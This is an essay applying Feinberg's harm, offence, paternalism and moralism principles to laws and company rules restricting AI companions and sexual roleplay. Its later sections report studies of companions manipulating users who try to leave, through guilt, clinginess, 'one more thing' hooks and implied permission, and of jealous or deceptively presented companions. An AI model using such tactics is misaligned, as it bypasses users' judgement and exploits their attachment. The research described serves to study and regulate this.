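# Grounds for restricting AI companions: harm principles and moral standards

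## AI companions and the grounds for restricting them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for, or used in, a continuing personal relationship with its user. The relationship may be a friendship or a romance and may include sexual roleplay, in which user and chatbot act out a sexual scene in text, voice or images. Use is private when the exchange is visible only to the user and the provider's systems. Governments and companies have nevertheless begun to restrict companions, for different reasons. Some people fear that companions harm their users or lead them to mistreat others. Others worry about children, and some think that part of the conduct is wrong in itself. Philosophers of law have long argued over which of these reasons can justify telling an adult what to do in private.

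### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Researchers define AI companions in slightly different ways. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines them by the social companionship they offer, which may be friendship, mentorship, a family tie or a romance. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) also defines them by appearance and marketing, since users customise the chatbot into a partner-like avatar and the company sells it for friendship, emotional support and romance. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. There were 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five widely used ones. These apps let users set a companion's gender, age and background story, and they offer synthetic voices, generated images and video calls.

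Companies do not sell general assistants such as ChatGPT mainly as companions, but people use them that way, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that this use is growing. *Digital Companionship* (2025) puts ChatGPT and Replika at different points on one spectrum. People who talk to an assistant tend to see a clear boundary between themselves and the machine and to treat the exchange as a transaction, but this can change with use. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes how users find new roles for a chatbot through experiment and repetition. Companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, so only a system's purpose, and the settings that serve it, make it a companion.

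This makes rules hard to draft. A law that covers only apps marketed for companionship leaves out users who fall in love with an AI office assistant. California's broader 2025 law, SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, which include giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, outside the listed exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it meets this definition, and expects more chatbots to meet it as they improve. New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower because it also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain the user's history or start conversations unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

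### Who can restrict use

In the United States, most of the legislation comes from the states. Twelve had passed companion laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Three of the laws were in force, and nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content. The common duties towards adults concern disclosure, crises and false claims to professional credentials, so the laws mostly don't restrict adult romance or sexual roleplay. New York was one of the two states without special duties towards minors, but on 28 October its governor signed a law that bars providers from offering a dozen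 "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Regulators write the detailed rules and bring cases. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026. New York's new law allows the attorney general to sue developers, and the penalties can include damages, destruction of data and shutdown of the chatbot. Courts also hear claims under older statutes. Levy describes a suit in which eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

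Private firms can restrict the use of AI companions even when no law requires them to. A developer sets guardrails, which are limits on what its model will do, and these apply to any companion that runs on the model, however the user has configured the companion. App stores can also refuse to list a companion app, and payment firms can refuse to process its subscriptions.

Nearly all of these measures apply to providers. The classic philosophical debate concerned criminal law, which punishes the person who acts, and fining a company is milder than imprisoning a user. But a law that makes every provider block a kind of conversation takes it away from adults who want it, so the law needs a justification. A single company's refusal is different because its customers can switch to another provider, as long as one still offers that kind of conversation.

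### The Wolfenden Report

The modern form of the question comes from a British inquiry into the law on homosexuality and prostitution, which the government set up in 1954 under John Wolfenden. An 1885 act had made homosexual acts between men a crime, and by 1954 the courts were imprisoning more than a thousand men a year for them, according to the UK Parliament's page on the Wolfenden Report. The committee's report, published in September 1957, recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. It based this on the view that the criminal law should preserve public order and decency, protect citizens from what is offensive or injurious, and guard against exploitation and corruption, especially of people who are young, weak, inexperienced or dependent. Beyond those purposes, it said, there was a realm of private morality that was "in brief and crude terms, not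 the law's business", though it added that this did not condone private immorality.

A motion to carry out the recommendation failed in Parliament in 1960, and England and Wales changed the law only in 1967. The historian Jeffrey Weeks traces the committee's principle to *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill argued that the law should enter private life only to prevent harm to others. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, saw that the principle was worded broadly enough to cover the whole criminal law. He therefore asked in his 1959 lecture *The Enforcement of Morals* how far, if at all, the criminal law should "punish sin or immorality as such". His answer began a long dispute with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

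### Feinberg's four grounds

Wolfenden's formula groups together offence, injury and the protection of the vulnerable as reasons for criminal prohibition. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated them in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a four-volume work of the 1980s. Feinberg asked what counts as a good reason for a criminal prohibition, though a good reason may not be enough to justify one. The definitions below follow the quotations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*.

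Preventing harm to others is the least disputed ground for restricting AI companions. It is a good reason for a law if the law would be effective in preventing harm to people other than the person it restrains, and if probably no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values. Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wrongs that person. The harm principle is the view that only preventing harm to others justifies coercing a competent adult.

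Offence includes experiences that people dislike but that need not damage their interests, such as disgust, shame, embarrassment and shock. Under the offence principle, there is also a good reason to prohibit something if the prohibition would probably prevent serious offence to others and is probably necessary to do so.

Paternalism justifies restrictions as a way to prevent people from harming themselves, whether physically, psychologically or economically. Soft paternalism interferes with a self-regarding choice only when the choice is uninformed or involuntary. Hard paternalism overrides even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and thought the soft kind hardly counted as paternalism.

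Feinberg defines legal moralism as the view that the state may prohibit conduct because it is "inherently immoral", even if it neither harms nor offends anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this definition as incomplete, because most legal moralists treat immorality as a reason that other considerations, such as privacy and liberty, can outweigh. Feinberg's own ground for prohibition, preventing harm, must also be weighed against drawbacks.

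Mill, Feinberg, Hart and Joseph Raz are all called liberals and all reject legal moralism, but they accept different grounds for restriction. Mill's official position admits only harm to others, and Feinberg adds offence. Hart allows offence and paternalism in some cases, while Raz, who also defends a harm principle, allows some paternalism but not offence.

### Why offence matters little in private

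Of the four grounds, offence applies least to private use. Feinberg's 1973 chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, sets two conditions for relying on it. Universality requires that the reaction be one we could expect from almost any person chosen at random from the nation. Reasonable avoidability means that nobody can demand protection from an experience they could escape without unreasonable effort. A lurid billboard in Times Square and a naked passenger at the front of a bus are both hard to avoid. An obscene book on a shelf offends nobody, because the people who open it want what is inside and everyone else can leave it shut. A private chat is more closed than the book, since it has no cover or shop-window display for an unwilling person to see.

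Some people may take offence at merely knowing that such chats go on. Feinberg argues in *Offense to Others*, the second volume of the later work, that anyone who wants to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses must either rely on the offence principle or tacitly appeal to legal moralism (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others*, 2023). The offence principle looks like a weak basis for restricting companions. The Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy* cites survey data suggesting that nearly one in five American adults have interacted romantically with an AI companion, and a practice that common is unlikely to revolt almost everyone. If objectors are distressed because they believe the conduct is wrong, their argument depends on its wrongness and is therefore a form of legal moralism.

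The offence principle could still support a few narrow restrictions, such as limits on explicit advertisements for companion apps or on playing a companion's sexual talk aloud on a train. It could also cover a chatbot that turns sexual with an adult who came for friendship, because the user is then an unwilling witness. Keeping sexual content off until the user turns it on would address that case without a ban.

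### Six test cases

Harm, paternalism and moralism are harder to set aside, and they pull apart only when applied to particular uses. Six cases cover most of the disputed ground:

1. An adult's sexual roleplay with a fictional adult.
2. An adult who spends hours a day with a romantic companion.
3. A companion that imitates a real person without that person's consent.
4. An assault fantasy between fictional adults.
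5. A character presented as a child.
6. A 15-year-old user.

Case 1 is the simplest because it involves no minor, no violence and no real person apart from the user. A legislature might still order providers to block all sexual roleplay, for adults as well as minors. Its members could vote for the same wording on quite different grounds, and different evidence could support or undermine each ground.

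One member thinks that roleplay teaches users to treat real partners badly. This is a causal claim, so research can strengthen or weaken the case for a ban based on it, and good studies that found no such effect would refute it. According to Feinberg, the American Civil Liberties Union reasoned the same way about obscenity. It opposed suppression because the evidence of harm was grossly insufficient, and it would have changed its mind if such evidence had accumulated.

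A second member believes that users do not understand what they are dealing with. This is soft paternalism, as in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. An officer may seize a man who is about to cross without knowing the danger, but must let him cross if he still wants to after being warned. A ban that rests on ignorance would therefore be defeated by evidence that users know they are talking to a machine and know the risks, or by a notice that informed them. All twelve state laws already require notice that the user is talking to a machine. A notice would not answer a claim of compulsion, since people can be fully informed and still unable to stop. None of this would persuade a hard paternalist, who would have to be shown that roleplay leaves users no worse off.

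A third wants to keep minors out and sees no way to do so except by closing the service to everybody. This case depends on whether age checks work. Feinberg allowed that protecting children might be a ground for suppressing obscene literature, but he could think of no reason why limits on sales to children should work worse for printed matter than for cigarettes and whiskey. Whether age limits would work as well for a chatbot on a teenager's phone is a practical question, and the answer could change with the technology.

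The last member thinks sexual roleplay with a machine is degrading and wrong whatever its effects, so surveys of users' wellbeing or conduct are irrelevant to that belief. An opponent would have to argue that the conduct is not wrong, or that enforcing the ban would do too much harm. Feinberg made the second argument against laws on private morals, saying that authorities can deter what people do in locked rooms only if they can look into them. The argument needs some adjustment for AI companions, because the conversation already passes through the provider's systems. A filter can enforce the ban without police entering anyone's home, and the loss of privacy comes from a company screening intimate conversations.

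A legislator can hold several of these views at once, and the public reasons for a bill may not be the ones that motivate its supporters. According to *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg's chapter, people who want to ban something try to argue that it causes harm, even when this is unlikely, because nearly everyone accepts the harm principle and disputes the rest. One way to identify a supporter's actual reasons is to ask which findings would change their vote. A supporter who would keep the ban even if users were informed, unharmed and harmless to others, and age checks worked, is relying on moralism.

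## Harm to other people

A legislator who thinks sexual roleplay teaches users to treat real partners badly is appealing to harm to others, which requires a victim other than the user. The main candidates are a real person the companion imitates, the user's present and future partners, women as a group, and the chatbot itself, if it has interests.

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's definition

Mill's harm principle, set out in the first chapter of *On Liberty*, allows compulsion only to prevent harm to others. People may argue or plead with someone for their own good, "either physical or moral", but may not compel them. Mill applied the principle to public opinion as well as to law because he thought social pressure could be harder to escape than legal penalties.

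Mill adds two qualifications in a later passage, which Duff and Marshall (2015) quote in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*. When conduct damages other people's interests, society gains jurisdiction over it but must still ask whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Conduct that affects other adults only "if they like" should remain free, so a partner who willingly joins in a roleplay has no complaint under Mill's principle.

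In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of his work on criminal law, Feinberg requires that a harm be a wrong as well as a setback to interests. Legitimate competition, Husak's example in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, can set back a rival's interests without violating the rival's rights, so it is not harm in Feinberg's sense. Immoral behavior that makes nobody worse off is not harm in this sense either.

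A person's interests can be set back without causing them to suffer. Henberg, in *Taming the Beast*, a review of the book, explains that Feinberg stopped using suffering as the test for harm for two reasons. Unusually sensitive people may suffer from things that others are entitled to do, and a person's reputation can be damaged without their knowledge. In an essay on interests, Feinberg adds that bad luck can defeat an interest but only human beings can invade one. So if a companion's output injures somebody, the responsible party is a person or an organisation, such as the user or the provider.

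This definition has moral content, because judging whether a person has been wronged requires a view of what rights that person has. Husak notes that Feinberg knew he needed a theory of rights and did not claim to have one. The lack of a theory hardly matters for theft, since almost everyone agrees that people have rights in their property. People agree much less on whether a stranger violates your rights by flirting with a chatbot that has your name.

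### Rules for risk

Much of the worry about companions concerns what users might do later, so the principle has to cover risk. Under Feinberg's rules, the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a prohibition. The size of the risk can be thought of as the harm's gravity multiplied by its probability. The legislator weighs that risk against the value of the conduct, to the person who engages in it and to others, and against the liberty that a prohibition would take away.

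Harcourt (1999) notes in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that Feinberg also excludes minor harms. The multiplication is only a guide, since Feinberg expected legislators to compare interests by their "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas".

Husak thinks that if the harm principle covers risks of harm, it could fail to limit what the law may restrict. People who drop out of school may be more likely to commit crimes, but few would want to punish them for leaving. Feinberg sometimes limits the principle to "unreasonable" risks, which allows driving, medicine and building bridges. Husak replies that we then need an account of which risks are unreasonable, and that any such account must balance the risk-taker's interests against those of possible victims.

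Duff and Marshall distinguish two versions of the harm principle. Their Harmful Conduct Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Their Harm Prevention Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct whenever doing so would efficiently prevent harm, even if some of the conduct is harmless. Their example is the legal alcohol limit for drivers, which some people know they can safely exceed. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish these people, but the Harm Prevention Principle may, because a fixed limit prevents crashes.

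A ban on sexual roleplay for all adults would resemble the alcohol limit. Even if roleplay made some users dangerous, most would never attack anyone, so banning it for them would have to be justified as prevention. The provider's position is closer to another of Duff and Marshall's examples, in which someone leaves a gun in a car and a thief takes it and shoots somebody. Liberals disagree about whether an owner who did not mean to help shares responsibility. By the same reasoning, a provider whose companion urges a user to hurt his wife is easier to blame than one whose companion plays a love scene with a man who later hurts her.

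### Imitating a real person

In case 3 the possible victim has a name. Suppose that a man builds a companion from his former girlfriend's photographs and old messages and uses it for sexual roleplay. He shows it to nobody, and she never finds out. The argument that he harms her has three premises:

1. She has an interest in deciding whether anyone uses her identity for sex.
2. The imitation sets back this interest even though she does not know about it.
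3. He has no right to do this without her consent, so he wrongs her.

The second premise is the weakest. The example of a damaged reputation shows that people can suffer setbacks they never learn of, but a reputation consists of what other people think, and here no one else thinks differently of her. He could also have imagined the same scenes, and hardly anyone believes that a sexual fantasy harms the person it is about. The philosopher Carl Öhman called this problem "the pervert's dilemma" in a 2020 article on deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people. Öhman answered that a private deepfake may look no worse than a fantasy when considered alone, but that deepfake pornography as a social practice contributes to the unequal treatment of women.

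Another answer is that an imitation, unlike a fantasy, exists outside the user's head. It uses her photographs and words, and it leaves files that he could show to others or that someone could steal. The provider also holds a copy, so even private use exposes her to a data breach. These facts show that she is at risk of harm, but not that she has already been harmed.

Recreating a real person as an AI companion may also wrong that person without harming them. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, hold that human dignity gives people a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment. The former girlfriend could say that the user has reduced her to a sexual puppet. But their example of demeaning treatment is conduct that is both intended and understood to be grossly derogatory, and a user may have no such intent, as when a widower recreates his wife out of devotion.

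The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute offer a way to bring such wrongs under the harm principle. They argued in 2000 that sexual violence can violate someone's rights without harming them. As Duff and Marshall report, they also thought the harm principle permits a ban on conduct if leaving it lawful would be harmful. If the law let anyone make sexual AI companions that imitate their colleagues and neighbours, people might reasonably become wary of posting a photograph or a recording of their voice. That would be a loss even to people whom nobody had yet imitated. It is uncertain how large the loss would be if the companions used only text.

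Current laws differ in how much private use they cover. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish realistic fake sexual images of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The crime of publication does not cover an image that stays on its maker's phone. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. South Korea made it a crime in 2024 to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The American and English offences concern images that look real, so they generally do not cover a sexual text conversation with an imitation of a real person.

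Feinberg's rules give some support to this pattern. A convincing image can do grave and lasting damage if it leaks, while a leaked chat in which an AI plays a former girlfriend is humiliating but unlikely to be mistaken for a record of what she did. A restriction also takes little from the user, because he can have the same roleplay with a fictional adult. A rule that stops providers from offering sexual imitations of identifiable people without their consent therefore needs less evidence of harm than a ban on sexual roleplay.

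### Partners and future partners

A user's partner may also object that the user gives an AI companion time, affection or sexual attention that would otherwise go to the partner, that this leaves the partner worse off, and that the user owed the partner better. Even if the partner is worse off, it is hard to show that the user violated a right, because adults are usually entitled to give less to a relationship or leave it. Someone who promised fidelity, and understood the promise to cover chatbots, wrongs their partner by breaking it. But a state that does not punish affairs with human beings would need a special reason to punish affairs with chatbots.

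*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, under which a companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A wife whose husband prefers his chatbot could count as harmed on this definition even if he had not violated any of her rights. The comparison with a better design is still useful. The paper describes a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. If a different design would have left the user's friendships and marriage intact, a regulator could prohibit the jealous behaviour without prohibiting the romance. The paper presents most of its causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

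Users may also learn habits from AI companions that harm their future partners. A companion can agree to everything and ask for nothing, and a user who gets used to this may come to expect it from people. The argument does not depend on knowing who the victim would be. Husak imagines a school for bank robbers, which the state may close because robberies are likely to follow, even though no particular bank teller has a right that the school not teach. The weak premise is the causal one, because we do not know that roleplay teaches anyone to mistreat a partner, whereas the school exists to teach robbery.

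### Evidence on behaviour

Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on pornography. In 2016 Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus combined 22 studies from seven countries and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between using pornography and committing sexual aggression, which they defined to include verbal pressure as well as physical force. Statistically, differences in pornography use account for about 8 percent of the variation in aggression (0.28 squared).

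A 2020 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley reached a more sceptical result. As Rivers (2026) reports in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, a doctoral thesis on the law of AI, it found no correlation between nonviolent pornography and sexual violence and a slight positive one for violent pornography. The studies could not show whether violent pornography makes men aggressive or whether aggressive men seek it out. Ferguson and Hartley also reported that across whole populations, wider availability of pornography was associated with less sexual aggression, but many other things change in a society while pornography spreads, which weakens the comparison.

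Rivers finds no emerging consensus and sets the causal argument aside. Doing so seems right for case 1, since a scene between consenting adults is closer to nonviolent pornography, where the evidence of harm is weakest. It is less clearly right for case 4, the assault fantasy, which a later section covers.

Pornography is also an imperfect stand-in for a companion, because a companion replies to the user and remembers earlier conversations. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested companion use more directly in a trial reported in 2025. They randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by lonelier people choosing the chatbot. But three weeks is short, the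 participants reported on their own relationships, and the trial did not study sexual roleplay.

### A worked example

The uncertainty matters because a ban could either reduce or increase sexual offences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 adults use companions for sexual roleplay, and that they would commit 100 sexual offences a year if companions did not exist. If use raises that number by 10 percent, to 110, a fully effective ban prevents 10 offences a year. If use lowers it by 10 percent, to 90, the same ban leads to 10 more.

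The ban takes roleplay away from a million people in either case. If use raises the risk, the ban prevents one offence for every 100,000 people it restricts, and 999,890 of the million would have committed no offence that year. The case for the ban also depends on how serious the offences are. Ten rapes are a terrible harm, and many people would give up a form of entertainment to prevent them. Ten cases of unwanted touching are also wrongs, but they weigh less against the liberty of a million adults.

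An effect this small would be very hard to detect. A randomized trial would need to follow about 16 million people with companions and 16 million without them for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase from 100 to 110 per million at the usual threshold of statistical significance. No one will run such a trial, so legislators will have to act on indirect evidence, and the pornography studies leave even the direction of the effect in doubt.

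Some people hope that roleplay works as an outlet for dangerous desires, in which case a ban would increase offences. Rivers reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the same claim about sex robots because it has no empirical basis and the necessary data looks practically impossible to collect. So neither side should assume it knows whether a ban would increase or reduce offences. Feinberg's rules allow action on a small probability of grave harm, but only if there is some reason to think that the prohibition would reduce the harm. The case for acting is stronger when the risk is more specific, such as when a user tells a companion that he plans to attack a named woman.

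### The argument that sexual material subordinates women

Some feminists would object that counting extra offences misses most of the harm. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography helps keep women in an inferior position. In the 1980s, she and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted an ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and let women sue over it. Harcourt stresses that MacKinnon based her case on harm, not indecency. She held that pornography changes attitudes and "impel[s] behaviors", with devastating consequences for women.

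The argument is that much sexual material presents women as things for men to use and makes their inequality arousing, and that this material is so widespread that it shapes how men see women and how seriously they take a woman's refusal. Women therefore lose standing as equals, which sets back their interests and, because they are entitled to equality, also wrongs them. On this view, pornography can harm a woman even if neither she nor her partner has ever seen any.

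The philosopher Rae Langton made the argument more precise in 1993 by treating pornography as an act. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa said that black people could not vote, the words imposed a lower status on them as well as describing it. Langton argued that pornography can likewise rank women as inferior and make mistreating them seem legitimate. The comparison depends on pornography having authority, since a passer-by who said the legislator's words would not have taken away anyone's right to vote.

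Authority is the weakest premise of Langton's argument when it is applied to companions. Langton could say that pornography has authority for many young men because they learn about sex from it. But a companion mostly follows the user's lead, and an adult who writes half of the scene may not take the companion's half as instruction. This objection is weaker for a companion with a ready-made personality that millions of people use, because a company has decided how a woman responds.

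Rivers describes a version of this worry about sex robots. Programming a robot to always consent avoids simulating rape, but the lawyer Sinziana Gutiu objects that it would present women as passive and "ever-consenting". Sparrow similarly warns that it could spread the idea that women are always available for sex, which helps sustain rape. The objection also applies to a chatbot that never declines, so it covers case 1 as well as scenes of violence. It hardly applies to a woman's romance with a male character, or to two men in a story.

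Rivers's own argument is that sex robots may deepen the existing tendency to give women who report sexual violence less credence than they deserve, and so make it harder to enforce their rights. This could happen even if no user commits an offence. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because false beliefs about rape were common long before chatbots, and private roleplay may add little to them.

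Two replies to MacKinnon grant that pornography does damage. The philosopher Judith Butler argued that women can resist in the gap between the material and its effects, so censorship is not the only remedy. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who struck down Indianapolis's version of the ordinance in 1985, accepted that pornography harms women but thought that this "simply demonstrates the power of pornography as speech". Political speech can also change attitudes for the worse, and the American constitution protects it. Someone who cares more about equality than free speech need not accept this argument. Other feminists reply that women also make and enjoy sexual material, and that officials with the power to censor it have often used that power against sexual minorities.

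If the subordination argument succeeds, the harm builds up from many small contributions, none of which would matter alone. Duff and Marshall compare such harms to garbage in a river, which threatens health when everyone dumps it there. Husak notes that Feinberg thought licensing and regulation suited pollution better than criminal penalties. The equivalent for AI companions would be rules about the characters that companies offer by default, such as whether those characters ever say no. These rules would leave adults' own stories alone.

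### Harm to the chatbot

The last possible victim is the chatbot. For a user's abuse to harm it in Feinberg's sense, the chatbot must have interests, the abuse must set them back, and the chatbot must have a moral claim against such treatment. The first premise is the weakest, and the other two depend on it. Rivers assumes that the AI in sex robots will be unable to feel pleasure or pain, and observes that one familiar reason for laws against cruelty to animals therefore does not apply to these robots.

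People's sympathy for a robot is not evidence that it suffers. Rivers cites the case of an American military commander who called off the test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, because the test seemed "inhumane". The researcher Kate Darling expects, perhaps rightly, that legal protection for social robots will follow feelings of this kind, as she says laws on animal abuse did. The worry that people who abuse chatbots will go on to abuse people is another claim about behaviour, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the others.

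Anthropic has acted on the possibility that chatbots have interests. In August 2025 it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). The company said it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, now or in the future, and was looking for low-cost ways to reduce risks to the model's welfare in case such welfare is possible. It added that the feature was also relevant to alignment and safeguards.

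Anthropic based the decision partly on tests of Claude Opus 4 before release. It reported that the model had a strong preference against harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. The requests included sexual content involving minors and help with large-scale violence. A model trained on human writing, and then trained to refuse certain requests, could express distress whether or not it felt anything, so the tests are reasonable evidence of the model's behaviour but only weak evidence of suffering.

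Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude is not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. These rules do not treat sexual roleplay in itself as abuse. Since the user loses little, even a small chance that the model has interests could justify letting Claude end chats under Feinberg's rules. A law against sexual roleplay would need much stronger evidence, including evidence that the roleplay itself is bad for the model.

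## Protecting adults from their own choices

A romance with a chatbot may affect nobody except the user. Anyone who still wants to restrict it has to appeal to the user's own good, which is paternalism. Most liberals accept soft paternalism and reject hard paternalism, so they can support some rules for adult users while opposing others.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill argues that an officer who seizes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him, does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what you want and the man does not want to fall into the river. Once warned, people may decide for themselves, except for children, people who are delirious, and anyone "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection.

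Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on criminal law. He thought the state may stop people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially involuntary, or stop them briefly to find out whether it is. Few choices are perfectly voluntary, so he required only that a choice be voluntary enough for what is at stake. The standard rises as the possible harm becomes more serious, more likely or harder to reverse. By this standard, spending an evening with an AI companion requires less understanding than leaving a job to spend every day with it.

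In a widely used definition from his 1972 article *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. He called it pure when the law restricts the same people it protects, as a seat belt law does, and impure when it also restricts others, as a ban on making cigarettes does. Nearly all rules on AI companions are impure because they restrict providers.

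An impure paternalist rule can look like ordinary harm prevention because it stops a company from hurting its customers. Dworkin replied that people who breathe a factory's smoke cannot easily avoid it, while smokers could avoid the harm of cigarettes if they chose to. A ban on cigarettes therefore needs a paternalist justification. So does a ban on AI romance, but a rule against something that users never asked for may not need one.

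### What makes a choice less than voluntary

The defects in a person's choice that matter most for AI companions are ignorance, deception, manipulation, compulsion and crisis. We can use them to examine case 2, the adult who spends hours a day with a romantic companion.

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two women whose situations come close to this case. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Chen built a companion from recordings of her ex-boyfriend's voice and details of his life, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. According to the article, her use became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past.

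Not knowing a fact that mattered to them would undermine the women's choices. Neither seems to have mistaken the software for a person, but users may know less about what the provider does with their messages or how easily it can delete the companion. A notice can supply these facts.

Deception is worse than ignorance because the provider causes the mistake. *Playing Games with My Heart* found apps that advertised "infinite" memory, and a Replika feature that shows a diary of what the companion did and thought while the user was away. A user who believes the diary entries is deceived, even if he knows the companion is an AI, but one who enjoys them as fiction is not.

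Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving. It can work on someone who knows all the facts, so disclosure does not solve the problem.

Compulsion is harder to identify from outside. Hours of use do not establish it, since people also spend hours reading, gardening or with their spouses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wants to be rid of his craving from one who is content with it. A user who repeatedly tries and fails to stop resembles the first. Li, who valued her conversations, seems to resemble neither. Chen is a difficult case because she saw what the habit was doing to her but told Sixth Tone that she would gladly pay to have the companion back.

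A crisis, such as a night when someone is thinking of suicide, can make a person temporarily unable to choose well, which justifies temporary interference. It is the closest case on the list to the bridge.

A choice can be bad for someone and still be voluntary, because being unwise is not one of the five defects that make a choice less than voluntary. Trials that measure loneliness and dependence can show whether heavy use of AI companions is bad for people, but not whether people chose it voluntarily.

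### How companions respond to a goodbye

The most direct evidence of manipulation concerns the moment a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three datasets, 11 to 23 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half when people had exchanged many messages.

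The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai.

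The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the companion acted as if the user needed its permission to leave, for example by grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can be warm without trying to keep users from leaving.

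The audit does not show that companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some creators may have wanted their characters to be clingy. A model could also have learned such lines from romantic fiction. But a company can test for the behaviour and remove it, whatever the cause.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and was randomly assigned either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

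After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective manipulative reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. Even the least effective, in which the companion said it existed only for the user, kept them for 42 seconds. Curiosity explained part of the effect, as did anger, which led some people to write back to object. Enjoyment did not explain it. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

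The effect is clear but small in absolute terms. The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds, so someone who said goodbye five times a day would lose about seven minutes if it worked every time. Manipulative goodbyes alone can't account for the hours in case 2. Participants had also only just met the companion. A second experiment found no difference between people who had talked for five minutes and people who had talked for fifteen, but neither is comparable to a two-year relationship.

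In a final study, 1,137 people read an exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit, but the "one more thing" reply did not, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Competition may therefore remove the crudest tactics but not the "one more thing" reply, which works best.

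### Pressure in the rest of the app

*Playing Games with My Heart* documented dark patterns beyond the conversation in five apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). Dark patterns are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by distorting choices or information. The researchers followed a script in which they set up an account, explored the free features, and then paid for a subscription and cancelled it. Two people annotated each app independently after the first stage and then compared their results.

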